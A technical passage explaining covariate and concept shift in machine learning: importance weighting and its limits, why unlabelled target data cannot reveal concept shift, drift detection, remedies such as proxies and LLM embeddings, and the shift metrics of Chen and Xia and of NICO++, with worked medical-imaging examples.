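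Overlap also gets worse quickly as the number of input variables grows. If source and target are normal distributions that differ by one standard deviation in each of d independent variables, the effective sample size is n·e^(−d). That is 37% of the sample for one variable, and about 45 out of a million examples for ten. By the same formula, Bayram and Ahmed's 20,000 training points had an effective sample size of between two and three when the target moved three standard deviations along one axis. Random forests still lost little in these two-dimensional tests. Poor overlap rules out weighting but doesn't always ruin the unweighted model, because sometimes the relation continues in a way that the model happens to extrapolate well.

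Estimating the weights requires inputs from the target domain, but not labels. The obvious way is to estimate the two input distributions separately and divide the target distribution by the source distribution. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, Sugiyama and colleagues explain that this tends to work poorly because estimating a density is itself hard. Their method, KLIEP, estimates the weights directly, choosing them so that the weighted source inputs match the target inputs as closely as possible.

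Another approach is to train a classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and outputs the probability c(x) that x came from the target, then w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)). At x = 2 in the original example, c is 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82, which gives the correct weight of 4.5.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise the hospital system from a chest film, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. If a classifier this accurate is used to compute the weights, a typical source film gets a weight near zero, and the few source films mistaken for target films dominate the training. Many of the features that identify a hospital may have nothing to do with disease, so developers could compute the weights from medically relevant features only. They would then have to assume that the chance of disease given those features is the same at both hospitals.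 This differs from the original assumption and has to be justified separately.

### Networks that fit all their training data

Large neural networks can usually fit every training example, which leaves no training mistakes for example weights to redistribute. Byrd and Lipton tested what the weights do then. They trained a convolutional network on 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs, weighting mistakes on one class up to 256 times as heavily as mistakes on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect. Networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The 82% is somewhat inflated because it compares majority votes over nine runs. The effect of the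 weights also faded in a language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases.

These experiments weighted classes, as in label shift, rather than inputs, but the explanation doesn't depend on where the weights come from. A model that classifies every training example correctly can keep reducing the usual logarithmic loss by becoming more confident, so training never reaches a minimum. Earlier theory for linear models had shown that the boundary still converges to the one with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weights don't move this boundary. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies in the same place don't change the widest gap. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting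 for deep learning*, worked out the theory for weighted training in more detail, including for nonlinear networks under some assumptions.

Developers can restore some of the effect of importance weighting by stopping training early or by adding an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters and so limits the model's confidence. Byrd and Lipton found that the penalty worked but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They were uneasy about the penalty because it makes the strength of the correction depend on a setting unrelated to the shift.

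Wang and colleagues blame the loss function instead. Let z be an example's margin, which grows as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. When z is large, the logarithmic loss is close to e^(−z), and multiplying it by a weight w gives e^(−(z − ln w)). A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the margin, which matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they reach 500. With a loss that falls like 1/z, the same weight has the effect of dividing the margin by 256, however large it is.

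With losses of this second form, their networks did up to 9% better on test data than with the weighted standard loss. This is good evidence that large networks can respond to weights, but the weights no longer have their original meaning. The theory of Wang and colleagues, which concerns label shift with two classes, guarantees low error when the ordinary weight is cubed. If one class is ten times as common as the other in training, the weight becomes about 1,000 instead of 10. Their experiments covered label shift and changes in the mix of subgroups, so it is less clear how much the new loss helps with covariate shift more generally.

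Covariate shift still matters for large networks. Weights make no difference to the quadratic in the three-point example because it is already right everywhere. But they also make little difference to a network that has memorized its training set, even if it is wrong about new inputs, as it may well be in regions with few source examples.

### Comparing methods without target labels

Published results for adaptation methods often depend on settings chosen with target labels, which would not be available in practice. In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) compared 20 methods on simulated shifts and on 51 real source-target pairs from eight datasets of images, text, tables and brain signals. They chose each method's settings with scores that need no target labels, such as accuracy on weighted source examples. However, they used target labels to choose the score for each method,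 picking the one that gave the best average accuracy on the real targets, so the results are if anything slightly generous.

The table shows accuracy for some of the methods. The last column averages the results that Lalou and colleagues report for the eight real datasets, giving each dataset equal weight.

| Method | Simulated covariate shift, logistic regression | Simulated covariate shift, support vector machine | Real datasets |
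|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Weights from two density estimates | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Weights from two fitted normal distributions | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Weights from a source-or-target classifier | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Weights from KLIEP | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| CORAL | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| LinOT | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Training on labelled target data | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

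The simulated results largely follow the theory. Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary, and two of the weighting methods recover most of the performance it loses under covariate shift. The support vector machine can draw a curved boundary, so it loses little and weighting hardly helps. But not every weighting method helps logistic regression. KLIEP brings no improvement, and the classifier-based weights make it perform far worse.

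On the real data, most weighting methods did about as well as no adaptation. Lalou and colleagues suggest that the source and target supports often don't overlap, probably in all three image datasets, and that tuning then tends to choose nearly equal weights. If so, weighting is fairly safe on these datasets mainly because it barely changes the training. The exception is weights from fitted normal distributions, which did best on the simulated shift but very badly on the real data, where inputs have between 30 and 253 variables and need not be close to normal.

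CORAL and LinOT transform the source inputs linearly, rather than weighting them, so that their overall distribution resembles the target's, and then train on the result. This damages the simulated covariate-shift data, because moving an input while keeping its label breaks a correct relation between the two. On the real datasets, they were among the best methods, which suggests that many of those shifts are not pure covariate shift. Even so, LinOT closed only about a quarter of the gap between no adaptation and training on the target.

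Choosing the settings is a large part of the problem. On the simulated covariate shift with the support vector machine, LinOT's accuracy rises from 0.73 to 0.89 if target labels guide the choice, which is called oracle selection. Among the scores that need no target labels, the most reliable had a correlation of 0.71 with target accuracy. It measures whether a model adapted to the target, then adapted back using the predicted labels, recovers the source labels. Accuracy on weighted source examples had a correlation of 0.56, and three other scores were nearly useless, with correlations of 0.06 or less. Even with the two best scores, a value near 1 could mean a target accuracy anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

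Lalou and colleagues also tested deep networks that learn features whose distribution is similar in the source and target domains. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of household and office objects in four styles, the best of them raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.66. Training on the target domain gave 0.83. On brain signals, none beat the unadapted network, and one popular method, DANN, lowered accuracy from 0.54 to 0.41. These figures come from a single split of the data for each task, so small differences between the networks mean little.

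Every method in the comparison had access to inputs from the target it was tested on. Each weight has P_T(x) in its numerator, and a developer can estimate P_T(x) only from target inputs or from outside knowledge of the target population. A team that trains a chest-film model for hospitals that may later buy it has no films from those hospitals with which to estimate the weights, and weights for one hospital may be wrong for another.

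## Concept shift and why unlabelled data cannot reveal it

Unlabelled films from a hospital that buys the model would let the team estimate importance weights for that hospital, but would not show whether the same film should still get the same diagnosis. If P(Y|X) has changed, a predictor can be wrong about inputs that were common in training, even though the target inputs may look the same as before.

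### Two targets with the same inputs

Suppose that labels are either 0 or 1. The argument then has five steps:

1. The developers have labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Give them unlimited amounts of both, so that they know P_S(X,Y) and P_T(X) exactly.
2. They assume nothing about how P(Y|X) may change. If some target A fits what they know, so does a target B with the same inputs and the opposite label in every case.
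3. Any procedure for choosing a predictor gives the same result for A and B, because it starts from the same data.
4. Whenever the predictor is right about a case in A, it is wrong about that case in B. Its two error rates therefore sum to 1.
5. Its error rate on at least one of the two targets is therefore one half or more.

Guessing each label by tossing a coin gives an error rate of one half on both. Without target labels or further assumptions, no method has a lower worst-case error rate, however much data it uses.

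The same reasoning applies to changes milder than swapping every label. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) state the general point in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. If two hypotheses both fit the data and the assumptions but disagree about the target inputs, nothing available can settle which is right. It may be reasonable to assume that real hospitals never swap their labels, but this is an additional assumption. For example, if we assume that P(Y=1|x) changes by at most 0.05 at every x, this change can raise a classifier's error rate by at most 5 percentage points. But the limit of 0.05 has to come from target labels or from knowledge of the hospitals.

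Measuring how much accuracy a classifier loses under concept shift is as hard as correcting the loss. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that source data and target inputs determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if they also determine P_T(Y|X). The earlier medical test example shows why. Half the results at the second clinic were positive, which fitted three explanations. The rule "positive means sick" is 90% accurate if the disease became more common, 74% if doctors chose patients by test result, and 58% if the kits were faulty.

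Garg and colleagues still offer a way to estimate accuracy, which they call Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the source error rate. The share of target examples below the same threshold is then the estimate of the target error rate. On a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This suggests that on many common benchmarks a network's confidence falls roughly in line with its accuracy. But if someone swapped all the labels without changing the inputs, its estimate would still equal the source accuracy. Garg and colleagues accept that it, like any method of this kind, must fail on some shifts.

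### Assumptions that escape the argument

Unlabelled target data cannot reveal concept shift unless developers assume some limit on how P(Y|X) can change. Assuming covariate shift limits it only for inputs that also occur in the source. Suppose the source inputs are the odd-numbered marks on a long ruler, all with label 0, and the target inputs are the even-numbered marks, all with label 1. Covariate shift holds trivially because no input occurs in both domains, yet a rule that always predicts 0 fits the source perfectly and gets every target case wrong.

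The two sets of marks are also very close together. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes impossibility theorems by Ben-David and colleagues for cases like this, where the error can exceed one half even though covariate shift holds and the input distributions are close. Their measure of distance counts only differences that the model's class of rules can detect. Developers also need a single rule in that class to have low error on both domains, and they can't check this without target labels.

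The argument doesn't apply to label shift, because the target inputs then usually determine the new prevalence, as they did for the second clinic. But label shift requires P(X|Y) to stay fixed, which excludes new scanners and new definitions of a disease. Target inputs can refute this assumption if no mixture of the source classes could have produced them, but they can't confirm it. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) weakens the assumption, requiring only that some learned features of the input keep the same distribution within each class. This is more plausible, but developers have to find those features without target labels.

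Another option is to assume that some features have a stable relation with the label, even though the full input does not. Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Covariate Shift*, argue that this is the minimal assumption for domain adaptation. But it is difficult to choose the features. Johansson and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, where the label is 1 if the second input is positive. In the source domain the two inputs always have opposite signs, so either one predicts the label perfectly. In the target domain they always have the same sign, so a rule based on the second input still works perfectly, while the rule learned from the first is always wrong. Each input alone has the same distribution in both domains, so neither looks less stable than the other.

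Bouvier and colleagues replace the missing target labels with the model's own predictions. They report state-of-the-art results on a set of Amazon reviews, but in a case like this the predictions would be consistent with either choice.

Relying on stable features also discards information. In the linear model that Dharmakeerthi and colleagues study, the hidden factor behind the shift moves the inputs only in certain directions. The best predictor that uses only the remaining directions is the same in both domains. Their method looks for these directions by penalizing combinations of inputs whose variances and correlations differ between source and target. If the linear model is correct, the amount by which target error exceeds source error is guaranteed to be close to the smallest possible. However, this gap can be small even for a model that predicts poorly in both domains.

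Developers can also assume a causal structure. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) assumes that one hidden variable causes the whole shift, and that everything else keeps the same distribution once that variable's value is known. It aims to recover the best target predictor without target labels. This requires labelled data from several source domains and a proxy, which is a recorded measurement that depends on the hidden variable.

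### Why the relation changes

Unrecorded variables are a common cause of concept shift. Suppose that x is a faint shadow on a chest film, and that z is 1 if the patient has a fever and 0 otherwise. The shadow means pneumonia in 90% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without, at every hospital. At the source hospital, 80% of the patients with this shadow have a fever, and at the target hospital only 20% do. If nobody records fever, the chance of pneumonia given the shadow is

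source: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

target: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

The best answer for this film changes from yes to no. If fever is recorded as well, P(Y|x,z) is the same at both hospitals and only the mix of patients differs, so the same change is covariate shift.

| Error rate on films with the shadow | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer yes (best at the source without z) | 0.22 | 0.58 |
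| Always answer no (best at the target without z) | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Answer yes only if the patient has a fever | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The source data give no warning, because a model that outputs 0.78 for this film is perfectly calibrated at the source hospital.

A change in labelling practice can have the same effect even when no fact about the individual case is missing. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, mention food stamps, for which US states have different eligibility rules. Two identical households can therefore have different outcomes in two states. The missing input is the state's rule, so more detail about the households won't explain the difference.

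People's behaviour can change too. Senders of phishing emails stop using the words that filters look for, or put them in more polished messages. The filters partly cause this kind of concept shift, because the senders are reacting to them.

### The distinction depends on what developers record

Recording fever turned a concept shift into a covariate shift. Developers can do the same to any concept shift by adding the hospital's name as an input. A single P(Y|X) then covers both hospitals, and the probability of the diagnosis given the shadow is 0.78 at one and 0.42 at the other. No combination of film and name occurs in both domains, so P(Y|X) cannot differ between them, and even the target with every label swapped becomes a case of covariate shift.

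This changes what the shift is called but gives the developers no new information. It doesn't help with prediction, because the source has no examples with the target's name, so the source and target supports no longer overlap.

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on the choice of inputs. The distinction isn't arbitrary, because once the inputs are chosen, P(Y|X) either differs between two domains or it doesn't, and enough labels from both would show which. The distinction also matters in practice, since a predictor can use only the inputs it receives. In the example, a model that sees only the film can't predict well at both hospitals, but one that also sees the temperature chart can. Developers want inputs for which the relation to Y is stable and the source still covers the target. Film and fever together meet both conditions. With the film alone, the relation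 differs between the hospitals, and if the hospital's name is added, the source no longer covers the target.

A description of a domain gives a model more information than the domain's name, but less than a full record of the cause. Reddy and colleagues simulated several domains in which a hidden variable had a different average in each. Y rose with X within every domain, but a linear regression on the pooled data had a negative slope, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Adding summaries of each domain's inputs, such as the mean and quantiles of X, corrected the sign of the slope. Unlike names, summaries can be similar across domains, so a model trained on several domains has some basis for guessing how Y depends on X in a new one. The guess may still be poor, because hospitals with similar films can have different patients or rules.

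### Representations that discard information

If a form has no question about fever, that information is missing before training starts. A neural network can also lose information during training, and so create a concept shift that was not in the original inputs.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a simple example. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. One rule, "answer 1 between −0.5 and 1.5", is perfect on both. Now add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input:

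| | Original input | After the map | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Source | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Target | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Target | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Both domains are now uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so their inputs are indistinguishable. But their labels are opposite at every point, so for any predictor that uses the new values, the error rates on the two domains sum to 1. The map has turned a problem with a perfect solution into targets A and B.

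Johansson and colleagues give the general formula. If a representation maps many inputs x to one value r, the chance of the label given r is an average of P(y|x) over those inputs, weighted by how common each one is:

P_T(y|r) = Σ P_T(x) P(y|x) / Σ P_T(x), summed over all x that map to r

The source has the same formula with P_S(x) as the weights. Covariate shift changes the weights, so P(Y|r) can change even though P(Y|X) doesn't. The shadow calculation is a special case in which the discarded information is fever. The average stays the same if all the inputs that map to r have the same P(y|x), so it is safe to discard details that don't affect the label, such as the hospital's logo in the corner of a film. But developers need target labels to be sure that a detail doesn't affect the label in the target either.

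This is a problem for methods that learn features with the same distribution in both domains. DANN, for example, trains one network to predict the domain from the features and another to produce features that make this prediction fail. The features in the table above would fully meet this objective.

These methods also do badly when the prevalence differs. If the features have exactly the same distribution at two hospitals, any predictor based on them gives a positive answer for the same share of films at both. Edema was present in 2% of the NIH test films and 17% of the Stanford ones, so the predictor's error rates at the two hospitals would sum to at least 15 percentage points. Always answering "no edema" gives a sum of 19. Zhao and colleagues prove a related lower bound that also applies when the feature distributions match only approximately.

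In their experiments with DANN on three collections of digit images, accuracy on the target rose within ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. Digit frequencies differed across the three collections, so this result fits the theory. Other causes, such as overfitting to the source, could produce a similar curve.

### Drift over time

When concept shift occurs between two hospitals, a team can in principle collect labels at both before it chooses a model. This isn't possible for shift over time, because a model used for years will be applied to cases that don't exist yet. But labels for past cases usually arrive eventually, so the model's users can discover a change after it happens and retrain on recent data.

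Researchers who study change over time usually call a change in P(Y|X) real drift and a change in P(X) alone virtual drift. The word "virtual" is a little misleading, because covariate shift can make a model much less accurate. The distinction is useful for choosing a drift detector. Some detectors track the model's error rate, so they have to wait for labels. Others compare recent inputs with older ones and need no labels. These can catch virtual drift early, but they will miss real drift if P(X) stays the same, and they can raise a false alarm when the inputs change harmlessly.

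Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, measured how fast models of student learning go out of date. These models predict whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly. Lee and colleagues drew ten samples of 50,000 completed assignments from each of five school years, from 2019–20 to 2023–24. They trained models on each sample and tested them on other samples from the same year and from every later year.

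All five models got worse with age. Over four years, AUROC fell by about 0.03 for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a classic model with about 2,000 parameters. It fell by about 0.17 for the largest model, an attention-based network with 12.4 million parameters that takes individual exercises as input. A smaller attention-based network that uses skills instead of exercises also declined steeply. Size alone doesn't seem to explain these differences, because a recurrent network with nearly three times as many parameters as the smaller attention-based network declined less.

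Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to strict concept drift, with P(X) fixed, but their experiment can't separate that from other shifts. Over the period, the share of correct answers fell from 73% to 66% and the number of students on the platform changed severalfold. The first two years were also during the pandemic. The AUROC figures show how much accuracy a school would lose by keeping an old model, but not which part of the distribution changed.

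### Remedies

If labels follow from the inputs without noise, a single labelled target case can distinguish target A from target B. If the labels are noisy, it takes a few more. For example, 32 labelled films showing the faint shadow at the target hospital would estimate the chance of pneumonia with a standard error of about 0.09, easily enough to reveal a fall from 0.78 to 0.42. But 32 labels spread over hundreds of kinds of film reveal very little about any one kind, and they help only if a simple adjustment to the model can capture the change.

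Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tried to find inputs for which such an adjustment exists. They used US census data to predict income, recent moves and public health insurance. They paired each state or district, as a source, with every other as a target, which gave 2,550 source-target pairs per task and 7,650 in total. They wrote each table row as text, in the form "The [feature name] is [value]", and used a language model to turn it into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a small neural network on the embeddings of 20,000 source examples, and in some versions fine-tuned it on 32 labelled target examples.

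The next table covers the pairs in which the best method led the second best by more than one percentage point. It shows how often the network with embeddings came first, against methods that used the original table.

| Task | Without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on 32 target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Recent moves | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

The scores changed less than one might expect from these percentages. On public insurance, fine-tuning raised the F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) by an average of 1.2 points over all pairs, and by 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the largest change in P(Y|X). It makes sense that target labels help most where P(Y|X) has changed most. On those 500 pairs, the fine-tuned network beat XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, by 2.2 points.

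That comparison somewhat favours the network. Every method, including the versions "without fine-tuning", used 32 target labels to choose its settings. The fine-tuned network had another 32 for training, so it used twice as many as XGBoost. Zeng and colleagues checked whether the second batch was more useful for training or for choosing settings. Training was clearly better for recent moves and public insurance, but only marginally better for income.

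They also tried adding a description of each state's economy from Wikipedia, or background written by GPT-4, either of which could in principle supply the missing rule or circumstance. The added text improved the fine-tuned network on public insurance (by 1.4 points on average for the Wikipedia text) but made it worse on recent moves. The language model's general knowledge evidently doesn't always include whatever differs between the states.

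Collecting more inputs is the other main remedy. Reddy and colleagues compared models on eight tabular datasets using three nested sets of inputs: clear causes of the outcome, a wider set that added arguable causes, and everything available. XGBoost's average accuracy on new domains was 69.9% with the first set, 76.7% with the second and 77.0% with the third. A small neural network averaged 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Most of the improvement came from adding the arguable causes, so these results are better evidence against using only clear causes than for using every available input.

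Reddy and colleagues attribute the pattern to hidden confounding, in which unrecorded variables affect both the inputs and the outcome. Extra inputs would then help by acting as proxies for those variables. The shadow example shows how much an imperfect proxy can help. Suppose the hospitals don't record fever but do record whether the patient took paracetamol, and that 90% of patients with a fever took it, compared with 20% of those without. Assume also that, once fever is known, paracetamol use gives no further information about pneumonia.

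| Recorded input, for films with the shadow | Chance of pneumonia, source | Chance of pneumonia, target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Took paracetamol | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| No paracetamol | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Fever | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No fever | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The proxy reduces the change in the relation from 0.36 to 0.25 for one group and to 0.18 for the other, but only recording fever itself removes the change.

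Hidden confounding is a plausible explanation for the results on real data, but Reddy and colleagues don't establish it. They infer it because P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all differ between domains, but a change in eligibility rules combined with a change in population could also produce those differences. Their estimates of concept shift are also hard to interpret, because they are around 2 for seven of the eight datasets, while the maximum for a binary label is 1 bit.

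Reddy and colleagues derive a formula in which the terms for all the shifts cancel out under hidden confounding, and conclude that a model should learn a separate relation for each domain. But the formula can't hold in general. Suppose half the labels in each of two domains are positive, and a hidden variable swaps the labels between the domains but barely affects the inputs. The input then determines the label completely within each domain but carries almost no information about it in the pooled data, whereas the formula implies that the two amounts of information are equal. Learning separate relations is still sound advice in this example, but it requires labels from each domain or some other way to tell which relation applies.

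Proxies can sometimes provide that without target labels. At the target hospital, 34% of patients with the shadow took paracetamol. If the hospital knows the rates of 90% and 20%, it can calculate that (0.34 − 0.2)/0.7 = 20% of these patients have a fever, which makes the chance of pneumonia 0.42. The clinic's prevalence came from the same calculation. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* addresses the harder problem in which nobody has ever recorded the hidden variable, and uses differences between several labelled sources instead. Both methods require the proxy to depend on the hidden variable in the same way everywhere. If patients at the target hospital take paracetamol for headaches more often, the estimate will be wrong, and the unlabelled data may not reveal the error.

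## Measuring the two shifts in real data

Developers who have labelled examples from both domains can try to measure the size of each shift. For covariate shift, they compare the two domains' input distributions. Concept shift is harder, because a domain's P(Y|X) is undefined for inputs that never occur there.

### Where the source has no data

Suppose each domain has a labelling rule, f_S for the source and f_T for the target, that gives every input the label 0 or 1. The usual measure of concept shift is the share of source or target inputs on which the two rules disagree. With the Hanoi hospitals as the source and the NIH as the target, 38% of the target test films have the front-to-back beam, which is absent from the Hanoi collection. Even if the rules agree on every other film, they could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 38% of the NIH films, depending on how f_S labels the front-to-back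 ones. Collecting more films from Hanoi would not narrow this range. If the source and target supports don't overlap at all, the rules could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 100% of the target inputs.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove this in general. Changing P_S(Y|X) outside the source's support leaves the source distribution unchanged, so the average concept shift over target inputs is arbitrary whenever some of those inputs lie outside that support. This affects an earlier bound by Zhao and colleagues, which limits target error to the sum of source error, a distance between the input distributions and a concept-shift term. That last term is the smaller of the average concept shifts over source and target inputs. In the example, the average over Hanoi films may still be well defined. But if each domain has inputs that the other lacks,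 as with photographs and sketches, neither average is well defined, and nobody can estimate the bound from samples.

### Matching similar inputs

Chen and Xia's remedy is to compare each source input with similar target inputs, rather than with exactly the same input. They choose the pairs by optimal transport. Imagine the source distribution as heaps of sand, and the target distribution as the heaps that someone wants to make from it. Moving sand costs its weight times the distance, and optimal transport finds the cheapest plan. The plan also shows which source inputs go with which target inputs. The total cost then measures covariate shift, and the average difference in labels between paired inputs measures concept shift:

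S_cov = min over γ of { E_γ[d(x_S, x_T)] + β·H(γ) }

S_cpt = E_γ*[ W₁( P_S(Y|x_S), P_T(Y|x_T) ) ]

Here γ is a transport plan, γ* is the best one, and d is the distance between two inputs. W₁ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one label distribution into the other. For labels 0 and 1, it is the difference between the two probabilities of a 1. H(γ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the plan and a completely random pairing, and β is a small positive number. The H(γ) term penalizes plans that pair inputs too rigidly and gives "entropic" optimal transport its name.

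In the ruler example, the source is the odd-numbered marks, all labelled 0, and the target is the even-numbered marks, all labelled 1. No input occurs in both domains, so the old measure could take any value. Under the new definition, optimal transport pairs each mark with one next to it, and every pair has opposite labels, so the concept shift is 1, the largest possible value.

The penalty is included because several plans may tie for the smallest average distance. In the earlier example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and half the inputs in each domain have label 1. Every target input is to the right of every source input, so all plans have the same average distance, 2. One of these plans pairs only inputs with equal labels, which gives a concept shift of 0, and another pairs only inputs with opposite labels, which gives a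 concept shift of 1. Any positive β selects the random pairing, which gives a concept shift of 0.5. Chen and Xia prove that a positive β always makes the best plan unique.

But a single rule labels every input in this example correctly, so the relation need not have changed. When the domains are far apart, S_cpt mixes real changes in the relation with the ordinary variation of labels from one input to another. S_cpt is easier to interpret when the paired inputs are close together.

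The definitions lead to a bound on target error. If the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and label, then

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + L_h·S_cov + S_cpt

where L_h is the fastest rate at which the predictor's output can change with its input. For other losses, the two shift terms have extra multipliers that depend on how steep the loss is. The proof starts from one pair of examples:

|y_T − h(x_T)| ≤ |y_S − h(x_S)| + |h(x_S) − h(x_T)| + |y_S − y_T|

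The predictor's error on the target example is at most its error on the source example, plus the change in its prediction, plus the change in the label. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound. On the ruler, a predictor that always predicts 0 has a source error of 0 and an L_h of 0, so the bound is 1, which equals its target error.

Both shifts are hard to estimate from samples. In high dimensions, two samples from the same distribution can lie far apart, and this spurious distance shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of examples and d the number of input variables. With ten variables, halving it takes about a thousand times as many examples. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each domain's sample in two, measuring the distance between the halves, and subtracting it (after squaring) from the distance between the domains.

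The estimate of concept shift is the average difference between the individual labels of paired examples. Noisy labels make this estimate too high, because two draws from the same label distribution can differ. In a simulation with a true concept shift of 1, the estimate was too high by 0.14 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, by 0.49 when it was 1, and by 10.3 when it was 10.

### Enzymes, coloured digits and drawings

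Chen and Xia tried the method on data from a public contest to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure. The data cover 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. Chen and Xia used 60 families as the source and each of the other 120 as a separate target, and trained a small neural network on 20 input variables. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the actual target errors. Chen and Xia conclude that large concept shift between families explains why thousands of contestants struggled to predict the temperatures for new families.

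That may be right, but the agreement between bound and error is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimate of concept shift compares target labels with the labels of similar source examples. It is therefore close to the error of a simple predictor that copies those source labels, and we would expect it to rise and fall with a network's error whatever the cause. Chen and Xia also chose the 60 families with the lowest error in preliminary training as the source. The remaining families may have noisier labels, which would also raise the estimates.

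The other tests on real data used images. ColoredMNIST contains 70,000 coloured handwritten digits, sorted into two classes. Colour helps to predict the class, but its relation to the class is reversed in one of the three domains. PACS contains 9,991 photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Distances between pixels mean little, so Chen and Xia applied the method to the features that a trained network computes just before its final layer. They compared ordinary training with CORAL and MMD, two methods that make the features of different domains more alike.

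On ColoredMNIST, the bound followed the test error closely during training, and CORAL and MMD tended to have smaller bounds and lower errors. On PACS, the bound was much looser, though it moved in the same direction as the error within each run. The choice of β made little difference, at least on ColoredMNIST, where the estimated concept shift rose only from 1.45 to 1.49 as β increased from 0.001 to 0.2.

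These estimates describe one network's features at one point in training, so another network could give different values for the same pictures.

### The NICO++ metrics

Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *NICO++*, measured both shifts in several image datasets, including a new one they built to test trained models on several domains. The NICO++ dataset has more than 230,000 photographs in 80 categories, such as dogs, cacti and helicopters. All categories share ten domains: grass, water, rock, sand, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark. Each category also has ten domains of its own, such as a particular action or camera angle. Zhang and colleagues searched the web for more than 32,000 phrases like "dog sitting on grass", downloaded over a million images, and kept those for which two annotators agreed on both the category and the domain.

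Their measure of covariate shift, M_cov, is the discrepancy distance. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of allowed predictors, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Under zero-one loss, if every possible predictor is allowed, M_cov equals the total variation distance between the source and target input distributions.

Their measure of concept shift is the share of inputs on which f_S and f_T disagree. They calculate it over source inputs and over target inputs, and call the smaller value M_min and the larger M_max. Two bounds connect these quantities to error:

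R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + M_cov + M_min

R_T(h) ≥ M_max − M_cov − R_S(h)

The target error of h is how often it disagrees with the target's rule on target inputs. This rate differs by at most M_cov on source inputs. There, h can disagree with the target's rule only where it disagrees with the source's rule or where the two rules disagree with each other, which gives the upper bound. A similar argument over target inputs gives the other version of this bound. The lower bound follows because a predictor that fits the source's rule well has to be wrong wherever the target's rule is different.

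The next table gives the published estimates. The last two columns apply the bounds to a predictor that makes no mistakes on the source.

| Dataset | M_cov | M_min | M_max | Highest possible target error | Lowest possible target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 | 0.549 | 0.310 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 | 0.559 | 0.267 |
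| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 | 0.591 | 0.267 |
| MNIST-M | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.449 | 0.468 | 0.224 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 | 0.490 | 0 |

For NICO++ the lower bound is negative (0.192 − 0.338 = −0.146), so it rules nothing out. Zhang and colleagues conclude that concept shift limits what any method can achieve on the older datasets, while on NICO++ a good method could approach the accuracy of a model trained on the target. They recommend that benchmarks for unseen domains have large covariate shift and small concept shift. The advantage of NICO++ is entirely in concept shift, since its covariate shift is no larger than that of PACS given the uncertainty of about 0.03 to 0.05 in each estimate.

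### When a network stands in for the labelling rule

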